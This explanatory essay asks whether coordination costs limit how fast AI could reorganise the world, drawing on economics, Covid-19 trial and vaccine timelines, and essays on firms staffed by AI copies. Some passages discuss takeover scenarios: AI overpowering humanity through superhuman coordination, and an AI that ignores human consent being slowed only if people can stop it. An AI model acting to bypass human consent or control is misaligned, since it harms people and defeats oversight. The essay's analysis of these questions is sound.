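# Coordination problems as a limit on how fast AI systems could reorganise the world

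## What the argument says and the terms it uses

A coordination problem is a situation in which several parties could do better by acting together but fail to, or do so only with extra time and effort. Such problems occur in families, firms, markets and governments. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if human groups devote much of their intelligence to agreeing, supervising one another and waiting for permission, then AI systems that didn't need to do this could change the world far faster than any human organisation. Others reply that AI systems would have coordination problems of their own, and would still depend on people who disagree with one another. Both sides are mostly writing about agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results.

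### Basic terms

On a private road full of potholes, every household may prefer paying its share of a repair to driving over the holes, but the holes stay because each would most like the others to pay. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, explains such failures with Mancur Olson's 1965 work on public goods, which benefit everyone in a group and which nobody can withhold from those who did not contribute. One member's contribution hardly affects whether the group gets the good, so every member has a reason to free ride. Small groups have less trouble providing public goods, partly because they can enforce cooperation more easily.

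Parties can also fail to agree when nobody is free riding. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of two AI laboratories that might both accept a six-month pause. A laboratory that admits it would accept one weakens its bargaining position. It would like to offer a pause on condition that the other is willing too, but it cannot tell whether the other's answer is genuine. Even attempting talks can do harm, because if they collapse, each side has still learned something about its rival.

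Coordination cost is the time and effort people spend on agreeing, informing, supervising and enforcing, plus the output lost while they do so. Ten colleagues who meet for an hour to set the date of an office move have used ten working hours before the move begins. The cost arises even when coordination succeeds, and it may be high even if everyone agrees in the end.

A principal-agent problem is the loss that arises when someone acts on another's behalf with different aims or information. A car owner asks a garage whether the brakes need replacing. The mechanic knows and the owner doesn't, and the garage earns more if the answer is yes. ("Agent" has its older sense of a representative in this phrase, and need not mean a machine.)

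### The argument in steps

1. Groups of people waste much of the intelligence that their members have.
2. The waste comes from differing aims, slow communication and weak enforcement of agreements.
3. AI systems could avoid these losses.
4. So AI systems could act much faster than human organisations.

Experiments on small groups give the claim about waste only partial support. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects studies, most of which found that groups beat individuals at tasks such as mazes and vocabulary tests. But the gains grow more slowly than the number of people. In a 1952 experiment by Taylor and Faust, groups beat individuals at "twenty questions"-style problems, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In 2010, Woolley and colleagues tested groups on visual puzzles, brainstorming, negotiation and checkers. Groups that did well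 on one task tended to do well on others, and this had more to do with the members' ability to coordinate than with their average or highest intelligence.

That last result fits the argument that intelligence does a group little good if the group cannot coordinate it. But "waste" is a comparison with what the same people would achieve if they coordinated perfectly, and none of these experiments measured that. A handful of people solving a puzzle is also very different from a ministry or a car manufacturer. The premise seems plausible for large organisations, but these experiments don't support putting a percentage on the waste.

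Sotala gives the fullest account of what causes the waste. People have their own interests as well as the group's, which he regards as a natural consequence of evolution. They attach different concepts to the same words, and they can only listen or read so fast. If members might defect, the group has to spend resources on enforcement. Organisations also become less efficient as they grow, and small interest groups inside them can take over their goals.

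There are several proposals for how AI systems could avoid these problems. Sotala argues that designers might build digital minds without self-interest, particularly if there were many copies (running instances of the same AI model), since losing one would not seriously threaten their common purpose. None of them would defect, so they would not need policing. Carl Shulman makes a similar case for copies of emulated human brains whose motives are identical and stable. Another proposal is that two AI systems with different goals could merge, meaning that they would be replaced by one system that pursues an agreed combination of those goals.

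These arguments concern designs that did not exist when Sotala wrote. He says that most of the cooperative advantages shrink to the degree that minds are hard to understand and modify. He also allows that uploads, hypothetical human minds transferred to computers, might cooperate no better than people do now. So running on a computer isn't enough for premise 3. The systems would also need shared aims and a way to keep them shared.

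### Intelligence and coordination

Stephen Casper argues in an essay discussed on the forum LessWrong that AI safety is a never-ending struggle over institutions. He doubts that any small coalition will use AI to take control of the world, because power is embedded in complex global structures that are hard to overthrow. A commenter replied that future AI systems would change those institutions, with "most coordination problems being things you can solve by being smarter". On this view, most present worries about institutions will be obsolete within a few decades, though the commenter conceded that something one might call institutional challenges would remain.

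"Solve" could mean that a more intelligent actor finds an agreement every party accepts, or that it reaches a position where it no longer needs their consent. Casper suspected that the claim relied on human institutions losing control. The commenter denied having a takeover by a small regime in mind, and thought that intelligence could solve coordination problems by more honest means than people have used in the past. The distinction matters a lot for speed, because people need time to read an agreement, argue about it and vote on it, however well it is drafted.

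There is also reason to expect the remaining problems to be hard. Companies such as Uber and Amazon have made fortunes by bringing together parties who would otherwise have struggled to deal with one another. With rewards that large, someone has probably solved the easy cases already. This doesn't show that a much more capable AI would fail at the hard ones, but it gives some reason to question the word "most".

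The other claim comes from a forum commenter who doubted that the first AI slightly smarter than a human could take over the world. The commenter wrote that "raw intelligence, while important, is not the primary factor" in humanity's power over chimpanzees, and that accumulated knowledge and coordination through language explain much of it. The first human-level AI systems will arrive in a civilisation that already has both, so their advantage over people should be much smaller, at least initially, than people's advantage over other animals. A single AI would have to face all of humanity, much like a lone human facing a band of chimpanzees.

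A reply in the same debate accepted that power comes from coordination, but argued that AI systems that exchange information at enormous bandwidth and learn directly from one another's experience ought therefore to outdo human civilisation. A commenter on the forum post *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* argues that AI systems might overpower humanity through superhuman cooperation even if they never became superhumanly intelligent. The claim about chimpanzees can support either side, because it concerns the value of coordination and the dispute is over who will coordinate better.

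People may also get better at coordinating. The main idea of that post, which its author calls a musing, is that AI could improve human coordination before it leads to any intelligence explosion. For example, a software company might have an AI system record how its developers fix bugs and pass each solution to the next developer who meets the same bug. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI delegates that would represent a person's preferences and act for them, and warns that confidential tools of this sort could also help people fix prices or plan a coup. If such tools work, human organisations would lose less ground than the argument implies. Another commenter on the musing was less hopeful, saying that people have tried very hard to solve coordination problems for a long time and that these may be the last problems anyone solves.

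### The two replies

Anyone who replies that AI systems must coordinate with one another is denying premise 3. Different companies and governments will run different systems for different purposes, and those systems will have to bargain, verify what they are told and enforce their agreements. Sotala himself imagines coalitions of digital minds that keep each other in check until something upsets the balance. If this is right, AI systems will face some of the familiar coordination problems among themselves, and how serious those problems are is an empirical question.

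Because AI systems must also coordinate with people, the step from "AI systems coordinate well" to "AI systems act much faster" fails even if premise 3 is true. A million agents could agree perfectly on where to build a railway and still have to wait for the owner of the land, who may want to consult her family before selling. Evidence that agents work together smoothly therefore answers the objection about rival AI systems but not the one about people.

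Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this point in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that many social structures are inefficient or harmful but hard to change while respecting constraints such as legal requirements on clinical trials, people's willingness to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. An aligned AI, one whose aims fit with those of people, would not want to break laws or harm anyone to get round these constraints. In his account, the delay therefore depends partly on what the AI is willing to do. For an AI that did not care about consent, the delay would depend on whether people could stop it.

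*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls the same mismatch "asymmetric acceleration". Technology speeds up, but human thought, learning and the fixed schedules of institutions do not. The paper illustrates this by imagining the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening to people who are awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. It also compresses the century tenfold, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Some of the time people spend deliberating is therefore not wasted, because it improves their decisions, and an actor that cut it out would lose that improvement.

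### Where a project's time goes

Splitting a project's duration into four parts helps show how much a faster actor gains. Working time is spent thinking and doing the tasks. Internal coordination time is spent getting those who carry out the project to work to the same plan. Permission time is spent waiting for the consent of outsiders, such as regulators, owners, courts and voters. Physical time is the time that physical and biological processes take, such as construction, shipping or waiting for a trial's results.

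Suppose a company takes ten years to build a desalination plant. Its engineers need two years for design and calculation. Getting the departments and contractors to agree takes three years, and permits, landowners and a court case take another three. Construction and testing take two. Now suppose AI systems do the engineers' work ten times faster, and then the other delays are removed one after another.

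| What changes | Years needed | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 1 |
| Work goes ten times faster | 0.2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Internal coordination time also disappears | 0.2 + 3 + 2 = 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Permission time also disappears | 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Work takes no time at all | 2 | 5 |

Making only the work ten times faster saves less than two years of a ten-year project, and making it a thousand times faster saves only about two months more. Physical time limits the total speedup to five times. Internal coordination and permission take three years each, but removing permission looks far more valuable in the table because it comes last. Whichever delay is removed last appears to matter most, because three years is a larger share of the 5.2 years remaining at that point than of the 8.2 years remaining one step earlier.

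This arithmetic is known in computer science as Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites for computers with many processors. If a fraction f of a job can run n times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. With f = 0.2 and n = 10, the result is 1.22, which appears in the table rounded to 1.2.

Amodei calls the wider question "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when other things are in short supply. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). The economist Benjamin Jones turned the phrase into a model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In the model, the speed-up of research depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how productive it is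 at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Progress is proportional to (∫ r(j)^θ dj)^(1/θ), where r(j) is the output at task j and θ is a negative number. The more negative θ is, the more the weakest task determines the result.

At θ = −1 the formula is a harmonic mean, which is also how the speeds of successive stages combine in the plant example. But Jones lets the research manager move money between tasks, so when machines make some tasks nearly free, the savings go to the tasks that still need people. If AI can do a fifth of the tasks, starts out as cost-effective as people, and then grows in productivity without limit, Jones's equation for a fixed budget gives a speed-up of about 1.56, whereas Amdahl's law gives 1.25. How far this applies to a real project depends on how much money can speed up the remaining tasks. More staff may shorten a contractor's delay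 but probably won't bring a court date forward.

The table simplifies in ways that could mislead in either direction. The parts of a real project overlap. If the company had sought its permits during the three years its departments spent arguing, the plant would have taken seven years, and removing the arguments alone would have saved no time because the permits would still have taken three years. The shares also differ between fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest gains in areas such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can get far by reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains in drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The table also measures only the speed of one project, so it would not capture the benefit if a company with abundant AI labour designed twenty plants at once without finishing any of them much sooner.

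A more intelligent actor may also choose a different solution. It might notice that the town loses more water through leaking pipes than the plant would supply, and fix the pipes instead. The coastal authority then has nothing to approve. The fivefold cap applies only to building this plant in this way, so it no longer limits how soon the town gets its water.

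## Covid-19 trials and vaccines: what human coordination saved and what it could not

Medical research in 2020 came close to providing a comparison of well-coordinated and badly coordinated people working on the same problem. Such a comparison is a better test of whether human organisations waste much of their members' intelligence than puzzles given to small groups, which cannot settle the question. Within weeks of the outbreak, doctors all over the world began testing treatments for Covid-19, mostly in small, separate trials. Hospitals across Britain instead joined one large trial.

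### Two thousand trials

A drug trial usually divides patients into groups, called arms, that receive different treatments. A randomised trial assigns patients to arms by chance, so the arms should differ in little except the treatment. In 2021 Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, counted 2,024 registered trials of Covid-19 treatments worldwide, with 530,692 patients enrolled. Only 5% of the arms were properly randomised and large enough to give a clear answer, according to the figures reproduced in *WHO's global guidance for more effective and equitable clinical trials* (Moorthy, 2024).

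The good arms were larger than the rest, so the waste was lower than 95% when measured in patients. Of the patients, 26% contributed to useful evidence, and the other roughly 390,000 took part in trials from which doctors learned little.

Other counts give different percentages. Woodcock had earlier spoken of about 6% of arms, as reported in Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 should force soul-searching over fragmented US clinical trials system, Woodcock says*. A study of 500 early trials, *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, used different criteria and judged about 30% of them informative. Almost 85% of those trials were randomised, so a lack of randomisation cannot have been their main fault. More than half were in the middle phase of testing, where researchers often just want to know whether a drug deserves a larger trial. Not every small trial was a mistake, and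 the share counted as waste depends heavily on what one expects a trial to do.

Trials need to be large because most drugs that work have only a modest effect. Suppose 10% of patients would die without a drug, and the drug prevents a quarter of those deaths. A trial would need 2,005 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, according to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*. Among the randomised trials it covers, all registered by 3 April 2020, the median planned size of a treatment arm was 134 patients.

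Many of these trials also duplicated one another. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* found 562 randomised trials in the main American registry in June 2020, of which 132 were testing chloroquine or its close relatives. If each of those 132 had put 134 patients in an arm, they would together have had about 17,700 patients per arm, almost nine times the 2,005 needed. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys and counts planned patients, many of whom never enrolled. But it suggests that there were enough patients for a quick answer and that researchers had spread them across too many trials.

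Anyone could see the duplication by searching the registry, and the April review had already warned that it would delay answers about the main treatments. But the teams lacked a reason to give up their own trials and join somebody else's. Panellists at an FDA-funded workshop, whose slides make up the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2021), attributed the rush to start trials to a strong desire to help patients. Woodcock (2021), in *Re-evaluating clinical trials to ensure their effective progress*, adds that enrolment was often slow despite millions of infections, because researchers could generally set up trials only at the traditional sites.

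The premise about waste holds up well here, at least for this kind of research. But making each team cleverer would probably not have removed much of the waste, because even a brilliantly designed trial of 134 patients is limited by its size. The teams needed a common plan and someone with the standing to get them to follow it.

### RECOVERY

On 21 February 2020, a committee that advised the British government on respiratory viruses recommended central oversight of treatment trials. Horby, who chaired the committee, explains in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby* (2025) that one purpose was to stop trials from competing for patients. A subcommittee met four times and on 9 March recommended a platform trial, which tests several drugs at once and can add or drop drugs as results come in. Horby and Martin Landray, both of Oxford, went on to lead the RECOVERY trial.

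The researchers drafted the protocol, the instructions every hospital follows, on 10 March and sent it for ethics review on 13 March. The first patient joined on 19 March and the 10,000th on 14 May, according to the University of Oxford's *Drug Trials*. On 16 June the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths.

The result came 116 days after the committee's recommendation. Eighteen of those days passed before there was a protocol, mostly as internal coordination and permission time in the four-part division of a project's duration. Writing the protocol took about three days, and ethics review and preparations took six. The remaining 89 days went on recruiting patients, treating them and waiting to see who survived. The trial counted deaths over 28 days, so this stage would have taken at least 28 days even if every patient had enrolled on the first morning. Faster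 recruitment could still have shortened it, and was possible in principle, since *The RECOVERY trial platform* puts the trial's share of Britain's hospital patients in the first wave at 13%.

The same history describes how the design reduced the number of patients needed. All the drugs shared one comparison group, twice as large as each treatment arm. Testing four drugs this way takes six arms' worth of patients, whereas four separate trials with equal arms would take eight. The shared design also makes each comparison more precise.

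The Clinical Times gives the size of the effect: 25.7% of patients on usual care died within 28 days, against 22.9% of those on dexamethasone. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each of two equal arms is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% level of significance. It gives about 3,700 patients per arm. A typical small trial of dexamethasone would almost certainly have missed the effect, and doctors might have concluded that steroids were useless. UKRI's *Two years on* reports an estimate that the drug saved a million lives worldwide in the nine months after the announcement. UKRI, a public funding body, had joined another in paying £2.1 million for the trial.

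The RECOVERY trial's nine-day set-up drew on earlier work. According to the trial's website, part of the plan came from a "hibernated" study, one of eight that a British funding body commissioned after the 2009 influenza pandemic and kept ready. Regulators also hurried their approval, and the Chief Medical Officer's endorsement helped the trial gain hospitals' cooperation. In an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the infectious disease specialist Nicholas White writes that a national body received 1,600 applications from Covid-19 studies and approved 101 for priority support. He thinks only a few of the approved studies that reported results were valuable.

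Britain also coordinated well at home partly because it did not try very hard to coordinate abroad. Horby's committee had wanted British trials to align with international ones, but he found the international efforts fragmented and sometimes poor. Countries that sought strong alignment "struggled enormously", he said. His account calls for some caution because he is judging his own decision. Still, it fits Olson's point about small groups, since coordinating within one health service means satisfying fewer parties than coordinating among a dozen governments.

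### One vaccine, from sequence to authorisation

The American company Moderna and a US government research centre developed one of the first mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein instead of delivering the protein itself. Gigafact gives the dates of the steps up to the first dose, *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* gives the date the large trial started, and Health Desk's *What do we know about the Moderna vaccine so far?* gives the date the United States authorised the vaccine.

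| Interval in 2020 | Length | Where the time mostly went |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 January: published sequence to finished design | 2 days | Working time |
| 13 January–7 February: first batch for human trials | 25 days | Physical time |
| 7–24 February: finished batch to shipping | 17 days | Physical and working time |
| 24 February–16 March: shipping to first dose | 21 days | Permission time and preparation of the trial |
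| 16 March–late July: early trials | about 19 weeks | Physical time, mixed with the other three |
| Late July–18 December: large trial and authorisation | about 21 weeks | Physical time, then permission time |

Moderna's vaccine took 342 days, including two days to design it. Skipping everything before the first trial dose, including manufacturing the batch, would have saved 65 days and made the process about 1.2 times faster. Trials and review after that dose took roughly four fifths of the total time.

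The right-hand column involves some guesswork, because the dates show when a stage ended but not what people were waiting for. The 19 weeks of early trials are the hardest to assign. New Drug Approvals (2021) reports that volunteers had antibodies against the virus as early as day 15, so biology alone doesn't explain the whole interval. Researchers also had to try several doses, analyse results and prepare the large trial. Capable AI systems might have shortened some of this work, but the dates don't show by how much. Internal coordination between the company and the government centre has no separate row because the dates don't show how long it took either.

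Two days also understates the effort behind the design. Moderna says it had tested mRNA vaccines on more than 2,000 volunteers in nine clinical trials since December 2015. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, the inquiry's chair, Hallett, credits decades of research worldwide, including work on mRNA vaccines conceived as cancer treatments. Designing a vaccine for a virus from a less familiar family might have taken far longer.

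### What money and parallel work removed

Hallett says that a new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve. Much of that time passes between stages, because a company ordinarily waits for the results of one trial before it pays for the next. It also has little reason to prepare mass production of a vaccine that may fail. This caution makes sense for the company, which would bear the loss from a failure, while other people would get most of the benefit of speed.

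When governments pay early, public money takes on the financial risk and companies can run the stages of development side by side. The head of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the taskforce had to invest before anyone knew which vaccine, if any, would work. Moderna began its second trial, with 600 adults, on 25 May 2020, seven weeks before its scientists published preliminary results from the first. By early July it had arranged for two other companies to fill vials of the vaccine, which no regulator had yet authorised. British regulators also overlapped their work, assessing data as they arrived instead of waiting for the trials to finish, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) heard.

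People could have drawn up a plan this good in 2019. The plan required paying for some vaccines that nobody would ever use, and the emergency made that easy to accept.

Recruitment and infections were harder to speed up. A vaccine trial gives some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, an injection without it, and then waits for enough of them to fall ill. Suppose a trial has 30,000 volunteers, half of them on placebo, and needs 150 cases. If five in every thousand unprotected people fall ill each month, the placebo group has 75 cases a month and the trial takes about two months, assuming the vaccine prevents nearly all cases in the other group. If the epidemic dies down and only one in a thousand falls ill each month, the same trial takes ten months.

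Money can shorten this wait by paying for more volunteers, because twice as many volunteers produce cases twice as fast. So "physical time" isn't always fixed, and an organisation that recruits faster can shorten some of it. But more volunteers don't shorten follow-up, because learning how people fare three months after an injection takes three months.

### Avoidable delay and useful delay

Some of the fall in vaccine development time from ten years or more to eleven months may reflect time that institutions normally waste. White gives some support for this in his report to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, where he writes that early trials of new drugs for infections generally take at least one to two years but could take months in an emergency, and that the obstacles are "mainly bureaucratic rather than logistic". If he is right, much ordinary medical research is slow for reasons unrelated to biology.

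But people removed these delays without AI once they agreed on what mattered most, which counts against the idea that only a superhuman coordinator could do it. One reason they don't do it all the time is that priority only works if most projects don't have it. The 101 British studies moved faster because hospitals, reviewers and funders put other work aside. Abundant AI labour would help with the reviewing and paperwork, but not with the shortage of nurses or of patients willing to enrol.

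Some of the delay was also useful. When Horby's subcommittee ranked the candidate drugs on 9 March, it put remdesivir first, then Kaletra (a combination of two HIV drugs), then interferon, and steroids fourth. Most experts at the time expected antiviral drugs to do best, but the trial found that Kaletra did not improve survival and that a steroid did. A health service that had acted on its experts' best guess in March would have acted about three months sooner but used the wrong drugs. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, later listed promising treatments that had failed in large, rigorous trials. His list, which appears in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's slides, includes hydroxychloroquine, full-dose heparin for patients in intensive care and many of the antibody treatments given to hospital patients.

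A far more intelligent adviser might have ranked the drugs better, but it would still have had to persuade doctors, and without patient data it probably could not have been sure of its own ranking. In those 89 days, RECOVERY produced information that nobody had, and that information saved a great many lives.

Vaccine trials also provide information about harm. If 15,000 people receive a vaccine and none of them suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 5,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of people). Following the same volunteers for longer would reveal harms that develop slowly but few additional rare ones, which appear only when many more people have been vaccinated. Hallett found that regulators identified safety concerns quickly and that the vaccines harmed a small minority of people. She recommends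 giving regulators up-to-date patient data from across the UK. AI could speed up the analysis of these records if regulators have permission to use them.

Speed can also conflict with fairness to the people who will take a drug. White says that recruiting carefully from every group in the population makes a trial more representative but may delay the result for everyone. In a lethal pandemic, he would put speed and simplicity first. People who agree on the facts could still disagree with him, because this is a judgement about values as much as efficiency.

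The sharpest dispute of this kind was over human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the virus. Supporters, including the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, argued in 2020 that such trials could avoid months of waiting for volunteers to be infected naturally. They said the trials would need far fewer volunteers, and that young, healthy adults could knowingly accept the low risk, much as living kidney donors do. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable cure for a volunteer who became seriously ill. They also doubted that results from healthy young people would hold for the elderly, and argued that a small trial would reveal little about rare side effects.

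For Moderna's vaccine, a challenge trial could have saved at most part of the last 21 weeks, and only if researchers had prepared a suitable dose of the virus by the summer. A large safety study would still have been necessary. But the long wait for infections was partly a choice, because most authorities would not let researchers infect people on purpose. Britain eventually approved a study that infected volunteers with the virus but did not test a vaccine. It began in March 2021, three months after the country started vaccinating the public.

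## A company staffed by copies of one AI

If the teams that ran small Covid-19 trials in 2020 had all been copies of one mind that cared only about finding a treatment, they would probably have pooled their patients within days. Several writers have asked what an organisation of such copies could do. Nobody has built one, so the evidence is mostly theoretical. But the case is a useful test of whether AI systems could avoid coordination problems, because it starts from the very favourable assumption that everyone in the organisation wants the same thing.

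### Copied minds

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, which are software models of human brains accurate enough to do a person's work. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, mostly by accepting deletion. Because people work better at some hours than at others, a company could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. The company could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and make the next generation from whichever copy learned most.

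Copies start with the same motives, but different experiences might change them. Shulman proposes testing the original's loyalties thoroughly, letting each copy work only briefly, and then replacing it with a fresh copy of the same saved state. The replacement would lack anything the previous copy had learned on the job, such as how to calm a difficult customer. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what a job requires. But the new state would also contain any change in motives that came with the learning, so somebody would have to test it again.

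The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called the advantage "goal coordination". In a related passage, quoted in a comment on Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Bostrom writes that bureaucracy and agency problems offset the benefits of size in organisations run by people. The parts of an AI system need not have their own preferences, so the system could grow while avoiding much of those problems. It would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

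### Patel's automated company

The most detailed description of a company staffed by copies of one AI is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do basically anything a human can do, and asks what happens when every worker and manager is an AI.

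Patel's first mechanism is copying. Companies now find, hire and train their experts one at a time, whereas this company would train one expert and copy it. If the training cost $100 million and the company ran 100,000 copies, it would cost $1,000 a copy, so the company could afford to give every copy several doctorates' worth of knowledge. It could also copy successful teams and its chief executive. Sundar Pichai cannot personally oversee Google's 200,000 employees, but Patel imagines copies of an AI Pichai replacing all 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every change to the software and handling every negotiation. He argues that the principal-agent problem inside the company would then disappear, because no employee would be pursuing a private aim.

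Patel's second mechanism is pooling what the copies learn. He calls this merging, but it is different from merging two systems with different goals. A central AI would send out copies and absorb what each one learned. It could read their summaries, exchange the internal numerical codes models use to represent ideas, or have its own parameters edited to add a particular insight. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

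Scaling changes which jobs are expensive. An AI worker costs as much as the computing power it uses, so a thousand first-rate engineers need not be harder to find than a thousand mediocre ones. Patel thinks the chief executive's job would be the most expensive because better decisions in that role are worth so much. He suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for it.

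Most other jobs would need much less. Patel expects the company to make cheap specialists by distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one does. A specialist in running data centres might store details of every component in the building. Patel thinks the specialists would differ mainly in skills and still share most of their factual knowledge, because facts take up so little room. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, already stores more information about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has.

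Patel regards the last mechanism, the replication of whole firms, as the most profound. He takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why excellent companies don't multiply until their descendants take over every market. Branwen answers that companies are made of people, who can't be copied, so a new branch doesn't reliably inherit what made the old one good. An AI company could give a hundred copies of a gifted founder $100 million each, put them in different industries, and then build new companies from the most successful.

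Patel is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work, but he could still be fairly confident in each part of it. If the description required all five mechanisms to work, and they were independent, a 25% chance for the whole would imply about 76% for each, because 0.76⁵ is roughly 0.25. The 76% is only an illustration, because the mechanisms aren't really independent and the description could still be roughly right if one of them failed.

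Even if all five worked perfectly, the company would not finish every project much sooner. The desalination plant would still need five of its ten years for permission and construction. In one of Patel's own examples, the AI chief executive simulates how the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, would respond if Google bought eBay. A good simulation would save Google from attempting a hopeless purchase, but if the purchase looked promising, Google would still have to wait for the commission's actual decision.

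### Why companies stop growing

If copies are so cheap and loyal, why would there be more than one company? The economist Ronald Coase asked the same about human companies in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). He observed that prices determine where workers and materials go between companies, while managers direct them within a company by giving orders. Companies exist because using the market has costs, such as finding a supplier and negotiating a contract. But the more resources a company has, the harder they are to manage. According to a summary of the paper on Eli Dourado's website, a company stops growing when directing one more resource costs as much as relying on the market.

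Suppose a company's nth activity costs c × n to organise, because each new activity stretches its managers' attention further, and buying the same activity from outside costs m. The company grows until the two costs are equal, at m/c activities. If c is $2,000 and m is $40,000, it carries out 20 activities. If AI cut c to $200, it would carry out 200.

AI might also make markets cheaper to use, for example by finding suppliers and drafting contracts in seconds. If m also falls to a tenth, the company goes back to 20 activities, because both ways of organising have become more efficient by the same proportion. Patel expects the savings inside companies to be larger, since an AI can send its internal codes to an exact copy of itself, and it is hard to communicate more efficiently than that. That seems plausible for two copies of one model, although it depends on how much of a company's costs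 come from communication.

Dai argues that coordination costs among people rise faster than their number, which is why companies stop growing at a certain size. If all the workers were AGIs that shared the chief executive's intentions, the company would avoid almost all the costs that come from differences in values, including monitoring, auditing, office politics and trades that fail because each side hides what it knows. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the entire economy.

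One gain Dai mentions comes from mergers between monopolies. Suppose the only maker of a battery that costs $20 to produce sells it to the only maker of scooters, which has no other costs. At a price of P dollars, the public buys 100 − P scooters. If each company maximises its own profit, the battery sells for $60 and the scooter for $80, and they sell 20 scooters for a combined profit of $1,200. If they merge and supply the battery internally at cost, the best price for the scooter is $60. They then sell 40 scooters and make $1,600, and buyers pay less. Human companies can also merge, but they may lose the extra $400 to internal disputes, while Dai argues that a company of copies would keep it.

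### Moving control to the centre

Dai's proposal revives an old dispute about central planning. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planner with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no planner could have the information, because so much of it is what particular people know about particular times and places. For example, a shipping agent may know that a lorry is about to leave half empty, but it will have left by the time a ministry finds out.

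*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how AI might change this. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could be running two cafés in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. She puts in more effort if she expects to bargain for more of the proceeds later, and her share depends on who owns assets such as the ovens.

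Two numbers determine which form of ownership works better. The first, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés' ovens together. It is at least 1. The second, α, lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of her effort's value that a manager could achieve without headquarters. Let v be the value of a little more effort when she and headquarters run only her café. The two arrangements then differ in one part of her incentive:

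- if headquarters owns the ovens, λv/6
- if the managers own them, v/6 + αv/2

The fractions come from the Shapley value, a rule that pays people their average contribution over all the orders in which they might have joined. Central ownership gives the managers a stronger incentive if λ > 1 + 3α. It always strengthens headquarters' incentive, so it is better overall under this condition. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when directing the cafés together makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

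Hayek's objection enters the model as the assumption that only the local manager can hold the local knowledge, and that an oven is useless without it. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the ovens, so the managers should own them however large λ is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this assumption by turning local knowledge into data that can be transferred. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now find such patterns in its sales records. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

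Headquarters must also be able to handle all this information. If there are N cafés and it can process only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 6 if headquarters can process 20 of them. If AI lets it process all 100, λ need only exceed about 1.2. Many more businesses would meet the second condition than the first.

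These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, local managers cannot form an alliance without headquarters, and coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same factor however many cafés it covers. The managers also work harder when they expect to gain from it, as people do. Copies that shared the company's goals would not need that incentive, so the model's main reason for letting branches own anything would no longer apply. The model therefore fits a company with powerful AI at headquarters and people in the branches better than it fits Patel's company.

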